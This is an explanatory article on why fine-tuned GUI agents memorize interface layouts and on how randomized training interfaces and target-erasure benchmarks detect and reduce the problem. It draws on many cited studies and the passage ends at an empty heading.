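# Layout memorization in fine-tuned GUI agents, and training on randomized interfaces as a remedy

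## What does it mean for a GUI agent to memorize a layout?

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out instructions by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons of ordinary software. Developers usually make one by taking a model that already handles text and images and training it further on recordings of people, or of stronger agents, doing tasks on a computer or phone. Interfaces keep changing after the recordings are made, for example when a redesign moves a button or a user zooms out. Layout memorization means that the agent then chooses its action based on remembered positions or arrangements instead of the labels and functions of the elements now on the screen.

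Office automation had the same weakness long before language models. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes scripts from the 1990s to the 2010s that replayed recorded coordinates and failed when a button moved. Modern agents look at the screen before they act, but this should prevent such failures only to the extent that their clicks depend on what they see.

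The best agents now come fairly close to people. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Its success rate ranged from 85.4% on Linux to 41.7% on iOS, while the human rate stayed between 72.6% and 83.3% on every platform. Layout memorization is only one possible explanation for the model's wider range, since phones also require different gestures and controls.

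### One step of an agent

An agent works in a loop, and Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write one turn of it as

a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t).

Here g is the user's goal, o_t is what the agent observes of the interface at step t, m_t is what it has kept from earlier steps, and π is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action a_t. The software around the model carries out the chosen action, the screen changes, and the loop repeats.

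A GUI agent's action is a short piece of text. One model tested in *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) received a screenshot and the instruction to click the "Done" button. It answered with a click command and the point (639, 438), which is 639 pixels from the left edge and 438 from the top. Other models write only a pair of coordinates, or a call to a mouse function with the coordinates filled in. All of these models produce the digits the same way they produce words.

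Grounding means finding the element that an instruction refers to, usually by giving a point to click. It is a separate skill from knowing what to click. In an example from Wang, Sikka and colleagues, a model had to click "Notifications" in a sidebar. It correctly described the entry as below "Privacy and data" and above the security settings, but gave coordinates somewhere else.

The observation o_t can be a screenshot or an accessibility tree. An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on the screen and exists mainly for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. It lists each element's role (button, text field), name and position. An agent that reads the tree can answer with an element's label and let the surrounding software find the coordinates.

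Trees can lack information that an agent needs, though. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that about 43% of the elements needing a description had none in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. A tree can also mislead an agent by listing a pop-up dialog on the same level as the page behind it, so that the agent tries to press buttons the dialog is blocking (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026, *A11y-Compressor*).

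In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 15.6% of 358 desktop tasks from the tree and 7.0% from screenshots. They still chose screenshots for all their experiments because every platform can supply them. Most of the evidence on layout memorization concerns agents that read screenshots and must produce coordinates. An agent that reads a tree could in principle memorize too, for example by learning that the button it wants is usually third in the list.

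### How developers train one

*Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as further pretraining on interface data, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a pretrained model's weights to make recorded correct answers more probable given their inputs. It is called behavior cloning when the answers are the recorded steps of a person or a stronger agent doing tasks. A training example might pair a screenshot of a text editor and the goal "save the document" with the answer "click (1220, 40)".

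A click recorded as coordinates does not identify the button it was meant for. AndroidControl stores its clicks this way, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to work out what each click had touched by checking which elements' boundaries contained the point. Hu and colleagues note that recordings also show an interface as it was on the day, while the real one keeps changing. Because the clicks are stored as positions and the recorded layout stays fixed, training can reward an agent for remembering a position.

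Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share, and it sets how much the model can change. At rank 8, Wang, Sikka and colleagues trained about three million parameters, or 0.042% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

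Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the recorded answer with a score. For grounding, the usual reward is 1 if the predicted point falls inside the target element's box and 0 otherwise. In a common version, the model tries several clicks on the same screen, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. A click ten pixels from the recorded point but still on the button gets full reward, whereas SFT would push the model away from it. On a fixed set of screens, however, a click based on a memorized position gets the same reward as one based on reading the label.

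### The "Save" button

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent on recordings of one editor. The editor's toolbar has three buttons at the top right, in the order Share, Export, Save, and the recorded clicks on Save all fall near (1220, 40). An update then moves Save to the left edge of the window, near (60, 40). An agent that reads the screen still finds Save, but one that relies on memory clicks the empty space where Save used to be. The agent could have memorized any of several things that would lead to this error.

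The agent may have memorized an absolute position, so that it clicks the point (1220, 40) whenever the goal is to save. Its action then depends on the goal g and hardly at all on the observation o_t.

The agent may instead have learned a familiar arrangement, in which Save is the last button of a group at the top of the window, just after Export. Such an agent still uses the screen, but it looks for the shape of the toolbar rather than the word "Save".

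The agent may instead have learned a fixed sequence of steps. If every recorded session followed the sequence "type the text, click Save, press Enter in the dialog", the agent may repeat those steps even when the dialog is already open and covers the toolbar.

The update by itself cannot tell absolute position from arrangement, because both lead to a click on the same empty spot. Other changes to the editor can:

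| Change to the editor | Agent using an absolute position | Agent using the arrangement | Agent reading the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save alone moves to the left edge | Clicks the old spot | Clicks the old spot | Clicks Save |
| The whole group slides left, order kept | Clicks the old spot | Clicks Save | Clicks Save |
| Save and Export trade places | Clicks Export | Clicks Export | Clicks Save |
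| Save disappears, the rest stays | Clicks the old spot | Clicks the old spot | Finds nothing to click |

Of these changes, only sliding the whole group can show by itself that an agent relies on an absolute position. Swapping buttons can then identify an agent that passed the sliding test by relying on their arrangement. Cheng and colleagues use a version of the test in the last row. They cover or erase the target and record whether the agent still clicks there. If it does, that is strong evidence that the agent did not need to see the button, but it could have either remembered the point or inferred it from the neighboring buttons, which are still visible.

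Testing for a memorized sequence of actions requires a different test, in which the agent starts the same task from another state. *WorldGUI* (2025) does this for desktop programs by carrying out some actions before the agent takes over, and reports that performance falls sharply. Replaying a memorized sequence could explain the drop, but so could poor planning from an unfamiliar start. Stronger evidence of memorization would be an agent repeating a step that the screen shows is already done.

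### When remembering is useful

A remembered position is often right because designers follow conventions. Search boxes tend to sit near the top of a page, and confirm buttons at the bottom right of a dialog. These conventions help people find things without studying the whole screen, and they help agents too. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends stable layouts because they let agents apply learned patterns across different parts of a task.

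This kind of expectation is called a position prior, which is the probability a model gives to each screen location before it takes account of what is displayed there. A good prior helps when an icon is tiny or ambiguous, but it becomes a fault when it overrides what is on the screen. Wang, Sikka and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes the formula bar in Google Sheets for a browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top. The expectation is sensible, but the model should have corrected it using the bar's contents.

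Even stored coordinates do no harm if the agent checks them against the current screen. *EchoPath* (2026), a system for repetitive office work, saves the clicks from a successful run and reuses them later. Before each click, it searches the screen for an image of the saved target and corrects the coordinates if the target has moved. In the editor example, such a system would start with the stored (1220, 40), find Save at (60, 40), and click there.

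To identify harmful layout memorization, one has to look at cases where the agent's prior and the screen disagree, because using a prior is not in itself evidence of it.

### Why one view of each screen is not enough

Standard benchmarks contain few such cases and don't include them deliberately. ScreenSpot-v2, a widely used test of grounding, has about 1,270 tasks, each with a screenshot, a short instruction and a box around the correct element. A prediction counts as correct if the click falls inside the box (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). The hit rate, or share of clicks that are correct, is now high. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches 94.10%.

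If the old version of the editor were one of these tasks, an agent that reads "Save" and an agent that remembers (1220, 40) would both click the top right and score a hit. Because the button never moves in the benchmark, the two agents would get the same score. Wang, Sikka and colleagues make this argument against fixed-scene benchmarks in general.

According to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025), the original ScreenSpot benchmark spreads 1,272 instructions over a little more than 600 screenshots, so a typical screen comes up about twice. A model that had only memorized one spot to click, whatever the instruction, would do badly, but one that had learned where the targets of common instructions usually appear, such as search at the top and confirm at the bottom right, could still get many right.

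Wang and Huang's model drops to 55.22% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of the same design that uses professional software on screens of up to 5120 × 2880 pixels. Memorized layouts might account for part of that drop, but the result does not settle whether they do, because the targets are also much smaller and more crowded, and each still appears in only one place.

A test can separate memory from understanding by keeping the target and the instruction the same and changing the target's position. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserts an icon into real screenshots and moves it across a grid of 40 by 40 positions, for 48,000 trials in all. Wang, Sikka and colleagues take 390 steps from saved web pages and render each page in four versions, including one at 70% zoom and one with restyled and reordered elements. Because the steps are the same in every version, they can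 check whether a model that hit the target on the original page still hits it on an altered one.

### Domain randomization

Wang, Sikka and colleagues borrowed the idea of varying the scene from robotics, where it began as a training method. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a real table using only simulated images. They gave every training image random textures, lights, camera angles, object positions and clutter instead of making the simulator realistic, hoping the network would treat the real world as one more variation. On 480 webcam photographs, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. During training, the network sometimes learned only a position prior, placing every object at the center of the table, a failure that is relevant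 to GUI agents. Random object positions alone did not prevent this, but a lower learning rate helped.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes the principle by writing an image as o(x, e), where x is the relevant properties and e is the irrelevant ones. If the correct answer y does not depend on e, training over many values of e encourages the network to ignore e.

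Applied to software, this becomes interface domain randomization, which means training on many altered versions of an interface so that only what stays constant across them is useful. The editor's colors and fonts fit the role of e directly, since changing the theme doesn't move the correct click. Moving the Save button does move the correct click, so the button's position does not fit that role, and whoever shuffles the layout must compute a new answer for every version. The link between the word "Save" and its current position stays constant across the versions.

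## Why does training on recorded demonstrations reward remembering positions?

Behavior cloning scores a model only on the probability it gives to the recorded click, so training rewards reading the Save button's label only as much as it improves the model's predictions. When the layout hardly varies between recordings, that improvement can be tiny.

### The loss for one click

For a recorded click a, with goal g and screen o, the SFT loss is

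L = −ln π(a | g, o).

The loss L is zero if the model gives the recorded click a probability of 1, and rises as that probability falls. Training lowers the average of L over all recorded clicks.

Consider a model that never looks at the screen but has learned, for each instruction, how often the click falls in each place. Its average loss is the entropy H(a | g), which measures how uncertain the position remains for someone who knows only the instruction. A model that also makes the best possible use of the screen has an average loss of H(a | g, o). Entropy over a finite set of positions is never negative, so

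H(a | g) − H(a | g, o) ≤ H(a | g).

The left side is how much the model can reduce its loss by looking at the screen, and it can't exceed the entropy of the position given the instruction. If every recorded click on Save lands in the same place, that entropy is zero for Save, so training doesn't reward the model for looking.

### An example with ten slots

Suppose a toolbar has ten slots. Save is in one particular slot in 95% of the demonstrations, and in the rest it is spread evenly over the other nine. The entropy is then

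−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln(0.05/9) ≈ 0.049 + 0.260 ≈ 0.31 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. If the developer shuffles the toolbar so that Save is equally likely to be in any slot, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Looking at the screen is now worth more than seven times as much.

The training signal also changes once the model has learned how often each slot is correct. Each example pushes up the model's score for the correct slot with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that slot. After the model has learned these frequencies, the strength is only 0.05 for a typical demonstration but 0.99 for an exception.

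| | Save in one slot 95% of the time | Save shuffled over ten slots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clicks without looking | 95% | 10% |
| Average loss without looking | 0.31 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Average push toward the correct slot | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The exceptions account for about 84% of the remaining loss in the first column, so training still rewards looking at the screen, but only through one demonstration in twenty. With 200 recordings of Save, that is ten examples, which a large model could memorize individually instead of learning to read the screen.

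High entropy doesn't guarantee that a model reads the labels either, because the bound covers all the information a model could get from the screen. If the developer slides the whole toolbar around but keeps the buttons in order, the position of Save can again have an entropy of 2.30 nats. A model can remove all of that uncertainty by remembering that Save comes just after Export. To make the label matter, the developer has to shuffle the buttons independently of each other.

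A training set that covers many applications has a similar gap. "Save" appears in different places across them, so H(a | g) is large. But a model that recognizes an application by its colors can recall where that application keeps Save, so reading the label may again add almost no information about the action.

### Why the easier cue can win

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In one example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing once location no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes.

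They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. A GUI agent can't use that fix because it has to output a position, so it can't discard information about position.

In the toolbar example, the label is the better cue because it is right every time, while the usual slot is right only 95% of the time. A model may still learn to rely on the slot. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which networks relied on a feature linearly related to the answer over a more predictive feature whose relationship to the answer was nonlinear. Mapping the instruction "save" to a fixed spot is a simple lookup, while finding a word in an image and converting its location into coordinates takes much more computation.

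Once a network has learned the easy cue, it may never learn the other one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) traces this to the same shrinking push as in the table. When one feature is enough to get an example right, that example contributes little to the gradient, which leaves too little signal for learning other features. In one demonstration, a network had to separate two classes of points that required a curved boundary. After a slight shift in the data let a straight line barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not change this. The paper's proof covers only linearized networks with two classes and two features, so it suggests a mechanism for GUI agents but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

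### What a pretrained model brings

The star-and-moon network was trained from scratch, whereas a GUI agent usually starts from a model that can already read text in images. This difference could reverse the outcome. If the model already finds "Save" by its label, it gets most examples right from the start, so training produces little gradient toward using the button's position.

Research on language models supports this to a degree, though the experiments described here did not involve clicking. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on the finding that how much a fine-tuned model uses a feature can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned models on sentences that fit a grammatical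 rule and a superficial one equally well. It concluded that pretraining can teach models to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data. For question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on biased cues after fine-tuning.

A model that can read labels can still click the wrong slot if its reading is less reliable than its habit. Suppose that the pretrained model, using only the screen, gives the correct slot a probability of 90% and splits the remaining 10% evenly over the other nine. Its reading then favors the correct slot over any other by 81 to 1, while the training data favor the usual slot over any other by 171 to 1. If fine-tuning doesn't change the model's reading ability, multiplying these odds gives the lowest loss. When Save has moved, the usual slot is therefore favored over the correct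 one by about 2 to 1, and the model clicks the old spot even though it read the label correctly.

In this simple setup, reading the label beats remembering the position only if reading alone is right more than 95% of the time, which is how often the remembered position is right. A good current model is probably that accurate for a large button with a word on it, but may not be for a tiny unlabeled icon in a crowded toolbar. If so, models should rely on remembered positions mostly for targets that are hard to recognize.

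### Earlier steps as a misleading cue

The agent's input also includes its own earlier steps, which can mislead it in a similar way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on, even though braking is what turns the light on. On the road, it then fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without seeing the dashboard drives better.

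Tests on held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite results from a driving simulator, where a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the two policies drove, the one with the history averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. Similarly, in the video game Pong, adding the previous action to the picture lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the reward in play.

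The counterpart in a GUI agent is a memorized sequence, in which having just typed the text becomes the cue to click Save, whatever the screen shows. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to correlations between its current action and its history. Layout memorization differs in when it fails, since the car starts failing when the network's own actions replace the driver's, while a remembered position can stay correct for months until somebody redesigns the page.

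The same remedy still applies to GUI agents. De Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the suspected cue, for example by switching the brake light on and off and watching whether the driver's behavior changes. Shuffling an interface is a similar intervention because it moves the button independently of everything else.

### Coordinates are written as text

The way most models express a click makes it easier to separate the answer from the element. In UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open GUI model, every digit is its own token, as Neo, Zheng and colleagues, in *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, explain. The loss for a click is then a sum over digits,

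L = −Σ ln π(d_k | g, o, d_1 … d_(k−1)),

where d_k is the k-th digit. Any computation that produces the right digits gets the same loss. If "1220, 40" follows "save the document" often enough in the recordings, the model can learn it as a stock phrase.

Several research groups have identified this missing link as a weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, note that the model's only information about where something is on the screen comes from position codes attached to image patches, and that it has to learn on its own how to convert these codes into coordinates. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, point out that standard training never shows the model where its click landed. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) found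 that models often have usable information about an element's location but do far worse when they have to state it as coordinates.

The digit loss also ignores distance. If the target is at x = 1220, a wrong first digit can put the click a thousand pixels away, while a wrong last digit moves it by at most nine, but the loss treats the two digits alike. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the Phi-Ground model reduces this problem by giving partial credit to numbers close to the right one. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, argues that an uncertain model defaults to frequent token patterns, which pulls its clicks toward the screen's edges and common coordinate ranges. This tendency would be a position prior in how the model generates coordinates.

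Other designs change how the model expresses the location:

- *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) tried adding one new token for each coordinate value from 1 to 1,000, but judged this less practical for interfaces.
- *Hi-Token* (2026) uses separate tokens for the hundreds, tens and ones on each axis, which improved localization with three different base models.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues insert markers that act like the gridlines on a map. Fine-tuning with them raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 31.1% to 37.2%.
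- *MolmoPoint* (2026) has the model point by selecting pieces of the image.

*GUI-Actor* (2025) ties the click most closely to the image. Instead of having the model write coordinates, it trains the model to attend to the image patches that the target covers. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 38.1% for a version of UI-TARS about ten times its size, so writing coordinates seems to be part of what makes grounding hard. But the patches still encode their positions, and a model could learn to attend to the top right corner whenever the instruction is to save. On a fixed layout, the entropy argument applies to choosing a patch just as it does to choosing digits.

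### Evidence from inside the models

Neo and colleagues looked for the point inside UI-TARS-1.5-7B where clicks go wrong. They made 1,445 images, each with one colored square on a plain gray background, and asked the model to click the square. The square filled one cell of a 17-by-17 grid, and each cell matched one image patch. The model clicked the correct cell in 413 images (28.6%) and the cell directly below it in 837 (57.9%).

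They then used activation patching, which means running the model on one image while copying in internal values from its run on another, to see which values change the answer. Values from late layers (21 to 25) at the token that opens the coordinates strongly affected the first digit. This experiment used a single pair of images.

The claim that the model represents both the right and the wrong location rests on linear probes, simple formulas that Neo and colleagues trained to estimate a quantity from the model's internal values. Around layer 14, a probe could recover the square's true position to within 10 pixels on average. Probes for the position the model would click were off by 16 to 20 pixels, and another probe predicted with 80% balanced accuracy whether the model would click one cell too low. The model's confidence in its digits rose sharply in the last two layers, even when those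 digits were wrong.

The probes are good evidence that the correct location was available in the model but was lost before the output. They are weaker evidence that the model represented the wrong location separately. The wrong click was usually the true position plus one cell, so a probe could predict the wrong location by reading the true position and adding a constant.

The error also doesn't look like a memorized position, because the click followed the square around the grid. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that clickable things tend to be below whatever stands out, but they leave open whether the error is learned or comes from the architecture. They did not run the same test on UI-TARS's base model, so the study can't show that fine-tuning caused the bias.

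Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, studied the model's scores for the ten possible digits at the most important place in each coordinate, such as the 7 in 0.71. If a model is sure of a location, the scores should peak at one digit and fall away on both sides. Their Peak Sharpness Score is meant to capture this. They computed it on ScreenSpot for correct clicks, near misses and all other misses:

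| Model | Correct | Near miss | Other miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, without GUI fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B, fine-tuned for GUIs | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B, fine-tuned for GUIs | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The two fine-tuned models' average confidence did not differ significantly between correct clicks and near misses, but it was significantly lower for clicks far from the target. This is some evidence against the idea that most of these distant misses are confident recall of a memorized position, though the average could hide a minority that are.

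The score has a flaw that limits what one can conclude from it. It averages the steps between neighboring digits on each side of the peak, and in such a sum the intermediate values cancel. For a peak of height m at any digit from 1 to 8, the formula reduces to

m × (m − (v_0 + v_9)/2),

where v_0 and v_9 are the scores for the digits 0 and 9. A second peak somewhere in between, which is what one would expect if a remembered position were competing with a seen one, would leave the score unchanged.

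The table also can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because both fine-tuned models have 2 billion parameters and the untuned one has 7 billion. Tao and colleagues tested the accuracy of an untuned 2-billion-parameter model, which scored 17.7% against 75.1% for ShowUI-2B, but they report no sharpness score for it.

Their results do show that many misses are small. ShowUI-2B clicked inside the target 75.9% of the time and within 5% of the screen's size 84.5% of the time, so more than a third of its misses were close. *ConClick* (2026) found the same tendency across ten models and five datasets. Wrong clicks were at least 2.7 times as dense around the target as elsewhere, whatever size of area was used. Many of the close misses are probably due to imprecision. But on an ordinary benchmark a remembered position is often near the true one too, so a near miss doesn't rule out memory. Erasing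 the target tests for memory more directly.

### Changing the training data

To show that fine-tuning causes a position bias, an experiment has to change the positions in the training data and check whether the model's errors change with them. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) describes a case where the positions changed by accident. Its training data was recorded on phone screens generated by another model, which tended to leave out elements and center the rest. In one example, the real button was at the left edge (x = 149), but on the generated screen the agent clicked near the middle (x = 499). Fine-tuning on such recordings made the agent's clicks less accurate.

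In a controlled experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models to click an icon pasted onto screenshots. They removed all training examples with the icon in certain regions, then tested the models over the whole screen. The icon, the style of instruction and the set of backgrounds stayed the same.

| Examples removed by | Phi-3.5-Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 76.9% | 94.4% |
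| Vertical position | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| Both together, leaving a gap in one area | 53.9% | 77.4% |

Both models mostly handled a single missing coordinate, but did much worse when an area of the screen had no examples. Real interfaces leave such gaps because their controls cluster. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a benchmark that draws partly on real screenshots, reports that the average target is 29% of the way across the screen and 24% of the way down, and attributes this to toolbars and sidebars.

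Li and colleagues also checked whether the architecture could explain the weak regions they had found in existing models. Qwen3-VL-8B was less accurate near boundaries between image patches (49.0% against 54.1%), but the 32-billion-parameter version was not (53.4% against 52.5%). The 8-billion-parameter model's errors in its weak regions also had no common direction, so a simple offset is unlikely to explain them. Li and colleagues conclude that uneven coverage is enough to produce weak regions, but may not be the only cause in models that people use.

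This is the best evidence here that the positions in fine-tuning data affect where a model can click, but the failure differs from the one in the Save button example. These models had never practiced clicking in the missing area, whereas an agent that memorizes Save's position may still click accurately at the left edge for other instructions. A direct test of the entropy argument would fine-tune the same model on several versions of the data, with Save in its usual slot 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and then move the button.

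## Do agents click where a button was after it has been removed?

Some agents do, nearly every time. When Cheng and colleagues covered the button that OS-Genesis-8B was supposed to click, the agent still clicked within 50 pixels of its earlier click in 98.8% of cases. It is harder to tell whether the agent remembered the location or inferred it from the rest of the screen.

### How the test works

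Cheng and colleagues evaluated 18 open agents and published detailed results of this test for the eleven with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The screens come from collections of recorded phone tasks. For each agent, they kept only the steps that it had answered correctly on the original screen. Besides the user's overall goal, the agent received an instruction for the single step, of the kind "click the search icon". They then changed the screen in one of three ways:

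- Masking puts a black block over the target.
- Editing removes the target and fills the hole by blending in the neighboring pixels.
- Cropping keeps the target but cuts the screen down to the quadrant that contains it, which they enlarge to full size.

Their main measure is the drop in accuracy,

Δ = E[Acc(π(s, g)) − Acc(π(P(s), g))],

where s is the original screen, P(s) is the altered one, g is the goal, and Acc is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Every step was correct at first, so Δ is simply the share of steps that the agent now gets wrong.

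After masking or editing removes a button, a click on its old position is still scored as correct. An agent that needs to see the button should therefore lose a lot of accuracy, and a small loss means that the agent could produce the same click without seeing its target. Cropping, by contrast, keeps the button visible but changes its position, so an agent that reads the screen should lose little accuracy.

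The scoring is lenient. Both axes of the screen are scaled to the same length, and a click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of that length from the recorded point. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, this allows a horizontal error of about 150 pixels, so a click on a neighboring button could count as correct.

A stricter measure, visual memory consistency, compares the agent's two clicks with each other:

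VMC = (1/N) Σ 1(‖p_i − p_i′‖ ≤ 50 pixels).

p_i is the click on the original screen in step i, p_i′ is the click on the altered screen, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. VMC is thus the share of steps in which the click stayed in about the same place.

The reflection score is the share of steps in which the agent responds to the altered screen by pressing back or home, waiting, or declaring the task complete. It excludes some sensible reactions, such as scrolling to look for the missing button, and the agents had no action for reporting that the button was gone. UI-TARS-1.5-7B switched to another type of action in about a quarter of the masked steps, but its reflection score was only 4.0%.

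### Results with the target erased

The table shows seven of the eleven agents. All figures are percentages of steps.

| Agent | Steps lost, masked | VMC, masked | VMC, edited | Steps lost, cropped | VMC, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.3 | 94.4 | 83.5 | 98.8 | 86.0 |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 47.0 | 0.65 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 | 79.5 | 54.2 | 44.6 | 0.40 |
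| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 34.0 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 36.5 | 1.43 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 43.5 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 38.9 | 0.36 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 42.9 | 1.31 |

Masking the target barely changed the behavior of the two OS-Genesis agents and Aguvis-7B. AgentCPM-GUI-8B had the largest drop, losing half its steps, but it still clicked near the old spot 46% of the time. Across all eleven agents and both kinds of erasure, consistency never fell below 39%.

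The figures for Aguvis-7B are hard to reconcile. It lost 13.3% of its masked steps, yet 99.5% of its clicks moved by at most 50 pixels, and a shift that small should rarely make a correct click wrong under such lenient scoring. It lost only 1.8% when the target was edited out instead. The 99.5% consistency figure is probably the better guide.

Comparisons between agents are also rough, because each agent was tested on its own set of steps. Given the step instruction, UI-TARS-7B-SFT placed 87.8% of its clicks correctly on AndroidControl, compared with 54.0% for OS-Genesis-8B. The steps that a weaker agent gets right may more often have the button in a conventional place, where a position prior is enough.

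### Could the agent have guessed?

An agent might click on a vacated spot without remembering the button, although Cheng and colleagues interpret such clicks as spatial memory. Suppose Save disappears from the editor's toolbar, leaving Share, Export and a gap. A person told to click Save would probably try the gap. They could do this without having seen the editor before, because the instruction names the missing button and the other two are labeled.

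Covering a button with a black block marks where it was, making its position even easier to guess. How the button was erased made little difference for OS-Genesis-8B and Aguvis-7B, as would be expected if they were simply recalling its position. But GUI-R1-7B stayed near its old click in 79.5% of steps where the button was masked with a block and only 54.2% of those where it was edited out, so the block itself may sometimes have attracted the click. In one example, GUI-Owl-7B tapped the black block but looked for another route when the button had been edited out. AgentCPM-GUI-8B stayed near its old click more often after editing, perhaps because a black block is also an obvious sign that something is wrong.

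Stronger models can infer much of what a covered part of a screen contained. In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid private information in screenshots behind black boxes, mosaics or replacement text, then compared each model's plan for the next step with its plan for the unprotected screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans were the most consistent. They write that general-purpose commercial models inferred the purpose and structure of the hidden regions, and found that models specialized for GUIs did this less well. The experiment measured plans, not clicks, and hid private details rather than target buttons. Still, they treat consistency as a skill, while the erasure test counts it as memorization.

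The agents may also click because they rarely decline. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, asked models to locate icons that were never on the screen, such as a PowerPoint icon in an interface without one. The right response was that no such icon exists. On English interfaces, models gave it this often:

| Model | Correctly declined |
|---|---|
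| OS-Atlas-7B | 34.7% |
| Aguvis-7B | 38.3% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% |

The icon was never on that screen, so these models could not have remembered its position there. The prompt also told them to output only the coordinates of a box, so the figures may understate their ability to decline. Fine-tuning helped to some extent, with Qwen3-VL-8B declining 74.3% of the time after training on a mixture that included 10,000 interfaces labeled for such errors. Recorded demonstrations would not teach a model to decline, since every recorded click has a target.

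*VenusBench-GD* (2025) also found that models tend to invent a result when an instruction is impossible, and attributes this to the models relying too much on the instruction's text. In an example from *HalluClear* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL acted on a back arrow that was not on the screen. An inability to decline impossible instructions can explain why an agent clicks at all after its target disappears, but not why the click lands within 50 pixels of the old one. Landing that close requires either memory or a good guess.

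### Taking the screen away

Cheng and colleagues tested UI-TARS-7B-SFT without a screenshot or a step instruction. It still chose the right type of action in 39.7% of steps and got the whole step right, including the position, in 15.1%.

When the agent correctly chose to click, its click was within the 14% tolerance about 38% of the time (15.1/39.7). A random point would be within it at most about 6% of the time, since a circle of that radius covers π × 0.14² ≈ 0.06 of the screen. The agent had nothing to look at, so it was clearly using a position prior.

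When Cheng and colleagues gave the agent the screenshot with the target masked, still without the step instruction, its success rose from 15.1% with no image to 53.8%. Most of its correct clicks on missing buttons therefore depended on the rest of the screen. Cheng and colleagues call this global visual memory, in which the agent recognizes a familiar screen and recalls where to click. But inferring the position from the neighboring buttons would produce the same rise. The results do suggest that only a minority of this agent's clicks on vacated spots come from remembering a fixed position for the goal. The 15.1% is a rough estimate of what the agent remembers, though, because an agent trained on screenshots may behave oddly without one.

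### What cropping adds

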